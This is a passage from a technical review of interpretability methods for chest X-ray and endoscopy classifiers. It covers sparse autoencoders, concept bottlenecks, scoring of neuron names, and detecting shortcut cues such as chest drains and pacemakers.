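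They also report that the ten best features preserve 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at identifying anatomy. This percentage is a ratio of AUCs, and guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The full vectors had an AUC of 0.907, so the ten features reach about 0.80, or 73% of the improvement over chance. Autoencoders trained on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Yet these autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variance in the vectors they reconstructed, against 94.1% for the trained model, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features mean anything.

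### Changing a feature and watching the output

Sparse features allow the same kind of test as muting a unit. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, decompose the activations, change one feature, reconstruct them, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. For a feature with value $h_i$ and direction $d_i$, setting it to zero gives

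$$x' = x - h_i d_i$$

so the only change is the removal of that feature's part. In vision transformers for everyday photographs, Stevens and colleagues could suppress "sand" or "grass" while leaving other elements of the scene intact. They argue that TCAV shows only correlations by comparison. I think that's a little unfair, since TCAV does measure how the output responds to a change along the direction. But it measures only an infinitesimal change, while Stevens and colleagues remove the whole feature.

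The results for MAIRA-2 were much less clean. Bouzid and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote reports for 7,906 studies, and had a language model compare the new reports with the originals. About 35% of reports did not change noticeably. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely as intended. Most features mainly caused unrelated changes. In one case, strengthening a feature for notifying doctors by telephone added a pneumothorax and a second effusion to the report.

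This could be because the direction is entangled with others, or because adding it at every position in the text pushes the model into an unnatural state, as swapping units between films can. A high F1 score therefore shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature controls only what the description covers.

### The 5,000 patterns of CXR-LanIC

Tang and colleagues come closest to explaining a chest X-ray diagnosis with sparse features. Their classifier passes BiomedCLIP's image vector through three more layers to predict cardiomegaly, effusion, edema, consolidation and atelectasis. They decompose this classifier with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct different activations from the ones they take in. They train 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each and $k=32$. From these 1.5 million features, they select about 5,000 that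 they describe as interpretable patterns, including 1,500 for the lungs, 800 for the heart and 400 for devices.

The patterns in CXR-LanIC are candidates for naming and don't have names yet. The paper describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, writes a clinical description of each pattern, but later lists this step as planned. Tang and colleagues also plan to have radiologists check the explanations on 100 cases. For now, the evidence that the patterns are interpretable comes from inspecting the films that activate them most and comparing the wording of the reports.

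The transcoders' input is a more basic problem. Each transcoder receives 1,024 numbers, 512 describing the film and 512 describing its radiology report, including the radiologist's conclusions. A feature can therefore be active because the report mentions an effusion, even if nothing in the film's vector indicates one. The labels for the five findings come from the same reports, so the final model has indirect access to the answers when it predicts these labels from the patterns. It also can't explain a new film until a radiologist has reported on it. Training the transcoders on the image vector alone would fix both problems.

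The number of patterns is uncertain too, since it is 5,000 in the abstract and results but 500 to 1,000 in the method section. Tang and colleagues trained each transcoder on a random 95% of the same films, so many transcoders probably found the same patterns, and the researchers describe no step for merging duplicates. If every transcoder found the same 50 patterns, only 50 of the 5,000 would be distinct. The transcoders are also described inconsistently, with an output of 14 numbers when the activations they should reconstruct have 512.

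Their average accuracy of 0.88 is the original classifier's, and high accuracy is easy to achieve for rare findings. In CheXpert, a program that never predicted consolidation would be right on more than 80% of the studies, even if all the uncertain ones counted as positive. The 0.88 doesn't measure how much diagnostic information the patterns preserve.

### Units with names from the start

In a *concept bottleneck model*, one layer is trained to predict named concepts, so researchers don't have to work out afterwards what its units detect. The network then makes its diagnosis from those concepts alone. One example is XpertCausal, which Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) present in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. A convolutional network, InceptionV3, estimates the probability of 11 concepts, such as opacities, an enlarged heart and absent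 lung markings. A second stage uses these probabilities to predict five diagnoses and a "no relevant finding" label.

The second stage works from disease to concept. A radiologist specified which diagnoses can produce which concepts, and training adjusts the strength of each link. For concept $k$,

$$P(c_k=1\mid y) = 1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

where $\eta_{jk}$ is the chance that diagnosis $j$ produces the concept, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that it appears for some other reason. Suppose pneumonia produces consolidation with a probability of 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. A patient with pneumonia then has consolidation with a probability of $1-0.95\times0.3=0.715$. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, and consolidation is certain, Bayes' rule gives a probability of pneumonia of

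$$\frac{0.1\times0.715}{0.1\times0.715+0.9\times0.05}\approx 0.61$$

The actual model does this for all 11 concepts and every combination of diagnoses, using the estimated probabilities of the concepts.

Rafferty and colleagues trained and tested the models on 40,083 MIMIC-CXR films. XpertCausal had a mean AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 when training could link any diagnosis with any concept, 0.736 for an earlier bottleneck model, and 0.683 for an InceptionV3 that predicted the diagnoses directly. The unrestricted version learned some implausible links, including one from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", so the radiologist's links improved both accuracy and plausibility. I'd be cautious about concluding that a bottleneck beats an ordinary classifier, because 0.683 is low, and CheXNet had an AUC of 0.73 on its worst finding, though on different films and labels.

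The names are also less reliable than they look. A unit trained to predict the word "consolidation" in reports can respond to anything that predicts the word, and the convolutional layers before it are as hard to interpret as in any other network. XpertCausal's consolidation unit has an AUC of only 0.72. Some concepts also barely explain the diagnosis, such as "infection", one of the main concepts for pneumonia, and "pleural disease", the only strong one for effusion. The concepts and the diagnoses both come from phrases in the same reports, so part of the link between them may reflect how radiologists write.

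Fixing the vocabulary in advance can also hide what the network detects. XpertCausal has no concept for a chest drain, a pacemaker or a rib fracture. If the network detects a drain, it can use that information only by changing the probability of one of the 11 concepts. A film with a drain might get a high probability of absent lung markings, and the explanation for pneumothorax would then be radiologically plausible but omit the drain. Rafferty and colleagues plan to enlarge the vocabulary, which one radiologist designed. But each new concept needs labels and retraining, whereas TCAV can test a new concept on an existing network with a few dozen films.

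## How can one tell whether a unit's name is right?

Calling a unit an effusion detector implies that it responds when a film shows an effusion and seldom responds otherwise. Most naming methods test the first claim much better than the second.

Suppose a unit fires (has an activation above some threshold) on 80% of films with an effusion and 10% of films without one, and that 100 films in a set of 1,000 show an effusion.

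| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effusion | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The unit fires on 170 films, of which only 80 (47%) show an effusion. The ten films it responds to most strongly may still all show one. Ten films picked at random from the 170 would all show effusions less than once in 2,000 tries, so this would be evidence about the unit's strongest responses, but not about its responses to the other 160 films.

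The 80% is the unit's *recall* for effusion, and the 47% is its *precision*. With $r$ for recall, $q$ for the share of other films on which the unit fires, and $\pi$ for the prevalence of the finding,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

The same unit's precision is 84% at CheXpert's effusion rate of 40%, but 14% where only 2% of films show an effusion. A name that is usually right for hospital inpatients can therefore be wrong most of the time in a screening clinic.

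*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes giving each name an error margin, meaning the likelihood that an image shows the named concept if it activates the unit. For some units, this likelihood would be low. One scene unit that Sen Sarma and colleagues named "field" was active on 94% of field images and 75% of images for other names. If 5% of a collection were fields, only about 6% of the images that activate this unit would show one.

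Precision also depends on the threshold. If the effusion unit fired on 50% of effusion films and 1% of the rest at a higher threshold, its precision would be 85% at a prevalence of 10%. A name may be right only for strong activations, so it helps to test several thresholds and report the level at which the name holds.

### Choosing a score

A score for a unit's name should fall when the name is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

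| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The names "pet" and "animal" have the same precision, while "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same recall. The table uses the ordinary meanings of these terms, but Oikarinen and colleagues swap them because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's activity. Asking people whether a unit's top images fit its name measures only precision, so it favours overly broad names.

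They turned this idea into two checks on the scores themselves. The missing labels test removes a random half of the labels for a unit's correct concept, and the extra labels test adds random false labels until the total doubles. A good score should drop in both tests. They tried 18 scores on simulated units and on real units from vision and language models. To pass, a score had to drop for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

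Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 1% of films that show some finding. Its accuracy is 100%, and adding the label to another 1% of films at random only lowers it to about 99%, because nearly all the films still have neither the label nor a response. IoU, however, falls from 1 to 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested measures of how well a name fits a unit. They used units with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and scored each one with correct and incorrect names. A measure gets 1 if every correct pair of unit and name outranks every incorrect pair, and guessing gets about 0. Correlation got 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and precision on the most active images 0.67. Correlation probably did better than IoU because it uses the strength of each activation, while IoU needs one threshold that suits every unit.

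Network Dissection passes the missing labels test in its original form, but Khakzar and colleagues' version fails it. They add up the IoU only over films that contain the concept. If half of the films with consolidation lose their outlines, those films drop out of both the intersection and the union, and on average the ratio stays the same. (This follows from the formula and is not a published result.) The invented consolidation unit from the section on Network Dissection would keep its score of 0.045. Under Bau and colleagues' original rule, its score would fall from 0.040 to about 0.034, because the unit's marks on the unlabelled films would still enlarge the union.

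The modified rule therefore favours names that are too narrow, such as "consolidation" for a unit that responds to any white patch at the base of the lung.

### Chance, sample size and the choice of images

Picking the highest-scoring of many names inflates its score, because the top score is partly due to chance, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a name on images not used to choose it. Sen Sarma and colleagues did this in their web-search test. Three of the confirmed units, named "cars", "plant" and "field", did not reach significance in that test.

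A permutation test estimates how many names luck alone would produce. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, applied one to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, which they ran on emergency-department records. The concepts were diagnostic codes. They measured the association $I$ between each unit and each code, and defined the unit's *selectivity* for a code as that code's share of all the unit's associations:

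$$\text{selectivity}(k,c) = \frac{I(k,c)}{\sum_{c'} I(k,c')}$$

They then shuffled the records' diagnoses, keeping each patient's codes together, and counted how often the shuffled data gave values as high as the real ones. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, fewer than 1% of the units had both a significant association and significant selectivity. Selectivity is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the list of concepts. For example, if three concepts have associations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the strongest has a selectivity of 0.6, but adding a fourth concept with an association of 0.2 lowers it to 0.43.

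The same test would be easy to run on chest films by giving each film another film's outlines and repeating the naming. Suppose each of the 19 distinct concepts with outlines had a 0.5% chance of passing for any given unit by luck, independently of the others. About 9% of the units, or 93 of 1,024, would then get a name. The 0.5% is invented, but 93 is close to the 65 and 100 detectors in the CheXpert networks, so it would be worth knowing the real rate, which Khakzar and colleagues don't report.

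Small annotation sets make all of this worse. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured score can be from its true value. For IoU, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images on which the unit fires or the concept is present. When a method picks the best of many concepts, $\delta$ has to be divided by the number of concepts, which widens the limit.

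For one concept with 32 films, such as consolidation in the COVID-19 set, and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.24. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 18,000 films. The formula treats each film as a single yes-or-no observation, so it fits Network Dissection's pixel counts only loosely, and it gives a worst-case limit. But even the ordinary standard error of a score of 0.04 from 32 such observations is about 0.035, nearly as large as the threshold.

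Yan and colleagues also measured how often a unit keeps its name. They drew new annotation sets from the original by sampling images with replacement, 100 times in their main experiment, and named the units again each time. The table shows, averaged over units, how often a unit's most common name came up and how many names were needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
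|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2%, 2.1 names | 66.9%, 3.1 names |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 91.3%, 1.3 names | 51.2%, 5.9 names |
| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 27.8%, 7.0 names | 53.7%, 5.6 names |

One proposal is to report a short list of likely names for each unit instead of one. The procedure guarantees a minimum probability that the list contains the right name, if that name is among the candidates and truly scores better than the rest by some margin. Neither condition can be safely assumed for chest X-rays, where few concepts have been outlined and several of them overlap.

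Resampling shows only how the names depend on the choice of images of the same kind. Using a different collection can change the names much more. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) named the units of a network with two sets of everyday photographs in which objects were outlined, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units that responded strongly with both sets, 69 got very different names. Only seven of those 69 reached an IoU of 0.04 for both names, which suggests that few of them detect two things, one outlined in each set.

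An untrained network is another baseline, as in Arun and colleagues' randomisation test for saliency maps. If a network with random weights has nearly as many "lung" detectors as a trained one, most of the matches come from the architecture and the layout of the films, and the names are little evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Generated and edited images

When a concept has no labelled pictures, a text-to-image model can generate some. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates pictures of what a unit's name describes and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of its scores is an AUC, which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does.

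They first checked the method on output units, whose correct names they knew. Across four networks, the correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested names for hidden units near the end of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's names averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, while MILAN's averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, little better than random. MILAN often produces vague names such as "white areas", which are hard for the generator to draw, and this may partly explain its low scores. Scores were generally lower for earlier layers.

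However, prevalence has no effect on AUC, because AUC compares one film that has the finding with one that doesn't. The effusion unit at the start of this section has an AUC of 0.85, counting ties as half, which seems good even though more than half of its responses at a prevalence of 10% are to films without an effusion.

Generated images also make it hard to use a stricter score, because the comparison photographs count as negatives even if some of them show the concept. The missing labels test creates the same defect on purpose. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to measure how often a unit responds to its concept, and labelled real images to measure how often its responses are correct.

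Recent methods combine several measures. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* starts with a unit's average response to images generated from its name. Because a unit may respond strongly to many prompts, it adds an AUC that compares these responses with responses to random images. It also adds the correlation between the unit's responses to real images and an image-text model's estimate of how much of the concept each image shows. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) checks each name as part of the naming process. Its names had a higher average activation rate than those of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

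Other recent work still relies on the top images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests a unit's selectivity by giving a vision-language model the images that activate the unit most, with maps of where it is active, and using the model to judge whether a single visual feature explains all the images. This is a reasonable way to find units with mixed top images, but it would rate the effusion unit as selective because that unit's top ten films all show effusions.

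Using generated images to check a unit's name would require, for chest X-rays, a generator that can produce radiographs showing one finding without the others that usually accompany it. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that general text-to-image models may lack some concepts, and they list healthcare as future work. A generator trained on chest X-rays and their reports might add an enlarged heart whenever the prompt mentions an effusion.

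Editing a real film is a more direct test. Lee and colleagues distinguish methods that compare a concept with a unit's activations from those that change the input and measure how the unit's activation changes. If software removes only the fluid from a film, a unit that really detects effusion should stop activating, while the activation of a unit that detects the heart should barely change. The altered films that Singla and colleagues used to reverse diagnoses could be used for this test, but their generator also erased many pacemakers, so a researcher would have to check what else had changed.

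### What makes chest films hard

A unit can be given the wrong name when findings occur together, even if the collection is large and well labelled. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a unit responds only to the size of the heart, and fires on 80% of films with an enlarged heart and 5% of the others. Suppose also that the heart is enlarged on 60% of films with an effusion and 10% of films without one.

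| | Enlarged heart | Normal heart | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| No effusion | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |

Over all films, the unit fires four times as often when there is an effusion, but the separate columns show that effusions have no influence on it. A permutation test would still find the association significant, because the association is real. Testing a name therefore requires films with an effusion and a normal heart, and films with an enlarged heart and no effusion. Outlines also help, but a single cell of a 7-by-7 map can cover both the lower edge of the heart and the fluid beside it.

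Pneumonia and consolidation are harder to separate because they can occupy the same pixels. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from the film together with symptoms such as fever and cough, and the same white patch can come from blood or other fluid in the air sacs. A unit would be correctly named "pneumonia" only if it responded to consolidation caused by infection and not to consolidation with other causes. Clinical records could be used to test this, but outlines can't, because they record only where the patch is.

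The scoring rule can determine a unit's name for reasons unrelated to the concepts being compared. Suppose a box labeled "pneumonia" covers ten cells and the outline of the consolidation inside it covers six. A unit that marks one cell in the middle of the consolidation has an intersection over union (IoU) of 1/10 with the box and 1/6 with the outline, so it gets the name "consolidation" only because the outline is tighter than the box.

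A unit may also be named after an organ when it actually responds to a position. The heart, lungs and spine lie in almost the same place on every frontal film, so a unit that responds to a position will overlap with the organ found there. A convolution does not measure position directly, but the network surrounds each grid with zeros before most convolutions, and the effect of that border can spread far into the image over many layers. The average outline in Arun and colleagues' saliency study shows how much overlap position alone can produce.

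Swapping organ outlines between patients would reveal units that respond mainly to position. If a "left lung" unit scores almost as well with other patients' outlines as with each patient's own, its score comes mostly from the lung's typical position. Another check is to shift the film by 32 pixels, or one cell of the final map. A response to the organ should move with it, unlike a response to the image border. But shifting can't show whether a unit detects the heart or the spine behind it, because both move by the same amount. Telling them apart requires films on which a large effusion or a pneumothorax has pushed the heart to one side.

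The outlines reflect only one group of readers' opinions. On CheXlocalize, the saliency benchmark, the points radiologists chose fell outside other radiologists' outlines about a fifth of the time. The readers who graded COVID-19 films agreed only moderately about the type of opacity. Khakzar and colleagues don't report agreement between readers for their two annotation sets.

Disagreement between readers about the edges of a finding probably does little harm to unit names. If a unit marks one cell in the middle of a patch, and two readers each outline six cells including that one, the unit's IoU with both outlines is 1/6, even if the outlines differ at the edges. Disagreement about the type of finding is worse, because the same unit would be named a ground-glass detector based on one reader's outlines and a consolidation detector based on another's.

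### What the chest X-ray studies tested

Khakzar and colleagues compared two of their severity networks at several epochs with the same networks before training on BrixIA. The trained networks had more detectors. Detectors for consolidation and ground-glass opacity increased, while those for less relevant concepts, such as the left lung, decreased. They take this as a sign that the networks were learning patterns of disease. This shift supports their interpretation, since a fixed bias towards large or central structures wouldn't produce it. But the starting networks were already pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show how many names a network with random weights would get.

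They also show example films for some units, with the active areas highlighted. They don't report testing on held-out films, shuffling the outlines, trying a second threshold or counting how often a unit fires on films without its concept. They used both annotation sets together, so neither can be used to check the other. CheXlocalize could serve as an independent set.

Ngan and colleagues required a unit to match its region on more than 70% of films, a much stricter standard of consistency. But a unit that responds to the middle of the image, whatever is there, could meet this standard for the heart, because the heart usually appears there. Their muting experiments, like Singla and colleagues' swaps, measure whether units affect the diagnosis. They can't confirm that a unit's name is right, because a wrongly named unit can still affect the diagnosis a great deal.

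Khakzar and colleagues could answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that they aim to compare models, which requires only a consistent measure. If luck and overlapping concepts produced 20 false names in each CheXpert network, the weighted network would still have 80 correctly named units and the plain one 45, leaving the difference of 35 unchanged.

That reply holds only if the measure produces the same number of false names for both networks. If 20 of the plain network's 65 names and 55 of the weighted network's 100 were false, each would have 45 correct names. Yan and colleagues' results show that the reliability of names can vary enormously between architectures, but this is less of a concern here because all of Khakzar and colleagues' networks are DenseNet-121s. Weighting could still change the number of false names, for example by making units respond more strongly to a few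 unusual films. Repeating the count with shuffled outlines for each network would show how many names arise by chance, without any retraining.

The reply also applies only to totals. It doesn't support the claim that weighting produced pneumonia detectors, which depends on telling pneumonia from consolidation. Nor does it help with semantic attribution, which prints one unit's name beside one patient's film, because a wrong name is still wrong for that patient even if another model makes the same mistake equally often.

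## Can named units expose a model that relies on the wrong cue?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. A classifier that relies on one can do well on films like those it was trained on but fail when the cue is missing. A unit named "chest drain" that contributes heavily to a pneumothorax score gives a developer a specific fault to look for, which an accuracy figure doesn't.

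### Shortcuts in chest X-ray data

Some shortcuts come from pooling data from different hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 films from three institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers work at other hospitals, and found that performance varied substantially between hospital systems. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, cite the study as a case of networks that predicted the hospital, a useful cue because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

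In an invented example, two hospitals supply equal numbers of films, and 30% of the films from hospital A show pneumonia but only 2% of those from hospital B. About 94% of the pneumonia films then come from A, compared with 42% of the films without pneumonia. A classifier that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of (1 + 0.94 − 0.42)/2 = 0.76 across all the films, but 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than guessing.

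Chest drains cause a similar problem for pneumothorax. Many films labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain because doctors often use one to treat a large pneumothorax. If 60% of pneumothorax films and 5% of the others show a drain, a classifier that detects only drains has an AUC of about 0.78. But it misses every patient with an untreated pneumothorax, and these patients most need the diagnosis.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of the hospital problem, because their positive and negative films often came from different collections. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that most published papers took their comparison films from a collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 in Guangzhou. A network could tell these films from those of adult COVID-19 patients by chest size. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that COVID-19 models could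 rely on such confounding factors instead of signs of disease, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Batchuluun and colleagues' remedy is to penalise a network during training when its saliency map highlights areas outside the lungs more strongly than the lungs themselves. This should discourage reliance on a marker in the corner of the film, but it does little to discourage reliance on a drain that crosses the lung or on the size of a child's lungs.

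### What a name adds to a heat map

Take an invented film with a pneumothorax and a drain, and suppose the contributions to the pneumothorax total are:

| Unit | Signed contribution |
|---|---|
| Chest drain | +1.8 |
| Edge of the collapsed lung | +0.7 |
| All other units and the constant | −0.5 |

The total is 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.88. A saliency map would highlight the area where the drain and the edge of the lung lie close together. The table shows that without the drain unit, the total would be 0.2 and the probability 0.55.

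A unit's name can expose reliance on the wrong cue only when it is read alongside the unit's contribution to the prediction. "Support devices" is one of CheXpert's 14 training labels, so detecting drains is a legitimate part of a CheXpert network's task. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model represents from what it relies on for a given decision in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. A drain unit is harmless if its weight is large for "support devices" and near zero for pneumothorax.

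Network Dissection would have trouble producing this table, though, because chest tubes aren't outlined in Khakzar and colleagues' films. A unit that detects drains could even be named "pneumothorax", after the disease they treat. If a drain covers 5% of the box around each pneumothorax, a unit that marks exactly the drain has an IoU of 0.05 with the box, above the threshold of 0.04.

### Pacemakers in films of enlarged hearts

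Pahde and colleagues looked for shortcuts in networks trained to detect cardiomegaly on 28,878 CheXpert films. Pacemakers are more common in films with cardiomegaly than in those of healthy patients, and labels from an earlier study identify the films that show a pacemaker. The networks were a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, with accuracies between 0.80 and 0.83.

Their method for finding suspicious units doesn't need a list of concepts. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Each unit $k$ then has a list $r_k$ of its relevance on every film, and the distance between two units is

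$$d(k,l) = 1-\frac{r_k\cdot r_l}{\|r_k\|\,\|r_l\|}$$

Units that the network uses on the same films are close together. Suppose only the first of three films shows a pacemaker. Two pacemaker units with relevances of (5, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) are at distance 0, while a heart-border unit with (2, 2, 2) is at distance of about 0.42 from both. A program plots the units in two dimensions according to these distances, and people inspect the films on which the network uses any group that stands apart.

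In the VGG16, Pahde and colleagues found a group of units that focused on pacemakers. They also sorted the cardiomegaly films into groups that the network had classified in similar ways. None of these film groups clearly consisted of pacemaker films, but unit 436 was relevant to most of them and appeared to respond to pacemakers and similar objects. Its pacemaker label comes from looking at example films, so it has the weaknesses of any name based on top images. Since the unit matters for most kinds of cardiomegaly film, it may well respond to something besides pacemakers.

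They also measured how well single units and concept directions pick out films with pacemakers. They used validation films to choose the best unit in each layer, then tested it on new films. The table includes average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked films show a pacemaker. A random ranking would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of films that show one, which is probably only a few percent here.

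| Layer | Best unit: AUC | Best unit: average precision | Direction: AUC | Direction: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 4th convolution | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| VGG16, 10th convolution | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| VGG16, 13th (last) convolution | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50, 3rd block | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50, 4th (last) block | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
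| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Directions usually do better than single units, often by a wide margin. The exception is the last block of the ResNet50, where one unit detects pacemakers almost perfectly and does better than the direction. A direction can put all its weight on one unit, so a well-fitted direction should do at least as well as the best unit. The fitting presumably spread some weight over other units that were less useful on new films. So an ordinary network can have a unit accurately named "pacemaker", depending on the architecture and the layer.

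The best unit in the ResNet50's third block has an AUC of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.20, so a name based on it would often be wrong.

The bias scores also exposed errors in the labels. Some of the highest-scoring films labelled as having no pacemaker did have one. Internal detectors can therefore help find label errors even when their names are imperfect, since people can check a ranked list much faster than a whole dataset.

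These results show that the networks detect pacemakers and that the units involved are relevant to cardiomegaly. Pahde and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the networks lose when pacemakers are absent, but they did measure that kind of loss with a cue they had added themselves.

### A cue that is hard to name

For this test, they brightened 10% of the training films with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and no others, then trained new networks. They tested the networks on ordinary films and on films they had brightened whether or not the patient had cardiomegaly. The last two columns show the results after a correction described below.

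| Network | Ordinary films | Brightened films | Ordinary films, corrected | Brightened films, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Vision transformer | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Before the correction, accuracy on ordinary films did not reveal a problem, but on brightened films the vision transformer wrongly diagnosed cardiomegaly in 97% of the patients who did not have it.

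Looking at units did not reveal the cue. No group of units stood apart in the VGG16, and the films behind the most relevant units were hard to interpret. One unit in the last convolutional layer did distinguish the brightened films from the others, with an AUC of 0.97, but finding this required labels for which films were brightened. People looking at that unit's top films would see chest X-rays with nothing obvious in common except cardiomegaly. Grouping the films by how the network had classified them worked better and clearly separated the brightened ones.

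Network Dissection can only name features that people can outline in an image. This limits its use on the COVID-19 models, because differences between image collections often affect the whole image. For example, it can't name a unit that responds to slightly brighter images.

The correction needs a concept direction $v$ for the cue, fitted to films with and without it. It trains the network further with an extra penalty

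$$\big(\nabla_a z\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $a$ is a layer's activations and $z$ is the output. The penalty is large if the output changes when the activations move along the direction. It nearly restored the two convolutional networks but barely helped the transformer.

An alternative method removes the direction's component from the activations without retraining the model. This lowered the ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary films from 0.81 to 0.72, probably because the direction overlapped with real signs of disease. When Pahde and colleagues removed the component only for selected films, such as those where the cue seemed present, accuracy on ordinary films stayed at 0.81.

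Fel and colleagues automated more of this process. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify spurious concepts in a CheXpert classifier and trained the classifier not to rely on them. In a test where the cue and the diagnosis were correlated in the training data, accuracy reached its upper limit even for the combination of diagnosis and cue that the classifier handled worst.

They also found that training against an internal detector can make that detector unreliable. The network may move the concept to another direction or encode it in a way that no single direction captures. So the network may still be using drains even if a "drain" unit stops responding after a correction. In most of their settings, a new detector fitted after training recovered the concept. Editing the films would test directly whether the network relies on drains.

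### Instruments in endoscopy images

The clearest case of a unit exposing a shortcut comes from gut endoscopy. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet152 to separate normal from abnormal images, and it reached an accuracy of 0.953 on held-out images.

They explained it with *concept relevance propagation*, which applies the backward pass described above to one unit at a time. This gives the unit a relevance score and a heat map showing where its evidence came from. To find units for "instrument", they fitted concept directions for TCAV, took the 9 to 12 units with the largest weights, and inspected their heat maps. The heat maps for one of these, unit 1063 of 2,048, highlighted instruments, and the unit counted as evidence that an image was normal.

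Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others to test whether the model was wrongly treating instruments as a sign of health.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy with pasted instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 0.943 | 0.783 |
| Normal | 0.949 | 0.967 |

Both changes are in the direction predicted from the unit's relevance. However, a pasted instrument can also hide part of a lesion, which would itself lower accuracy on abnormal images. Pasting patches of healthy tissue of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from hiding the lesion.

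Applied to the same network and concept, TCAV found no significant effect of instruments. Storås and colleagues initially describe this as unsurprising, since instruments appear in both kinds of image, but the editing experiment shows that the TCAV result was misleading. Storås and colleagues suggest that the direction TCAV fitted for the concept may have been inaccurate.

The network's architecture suggests a more specific explanation. The layer studied feeds into average pooling and a linear output, so each TCAV run can only give a score of 0 or 1, as with a DenseNet's final feature maps. The polyp results fit this pattern, since all 20 runs gave a score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. For instruments, the sign probably varied between runs. A single unit was more informative here than a direction over all 2,048 units, whereas most of the pacemaker results showed the opposite.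 But concept relevance propagation works only if a single unit represents the concept, which isn't guaranteed.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Storås and colleagues chose the concept "instrument" in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for.

In one study, researchers added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand radiographs for estimating a child's age, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. A network counted as relying on the cue if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class when the cue was added to them. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10%.

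TCAV detected reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it had difficulty detecting reliance on blur even when they named it. To imitate a user who didn't suspect a shortcut, they compared the TCAV scores of ordinary clinical concepts in the two kinds of network. They found no significant difference, so a developer who looked only at those concepts would have had no warning. With a short list of concepts, this test could miss a modest difference, but the shortcut networks relied heavily on the cue.

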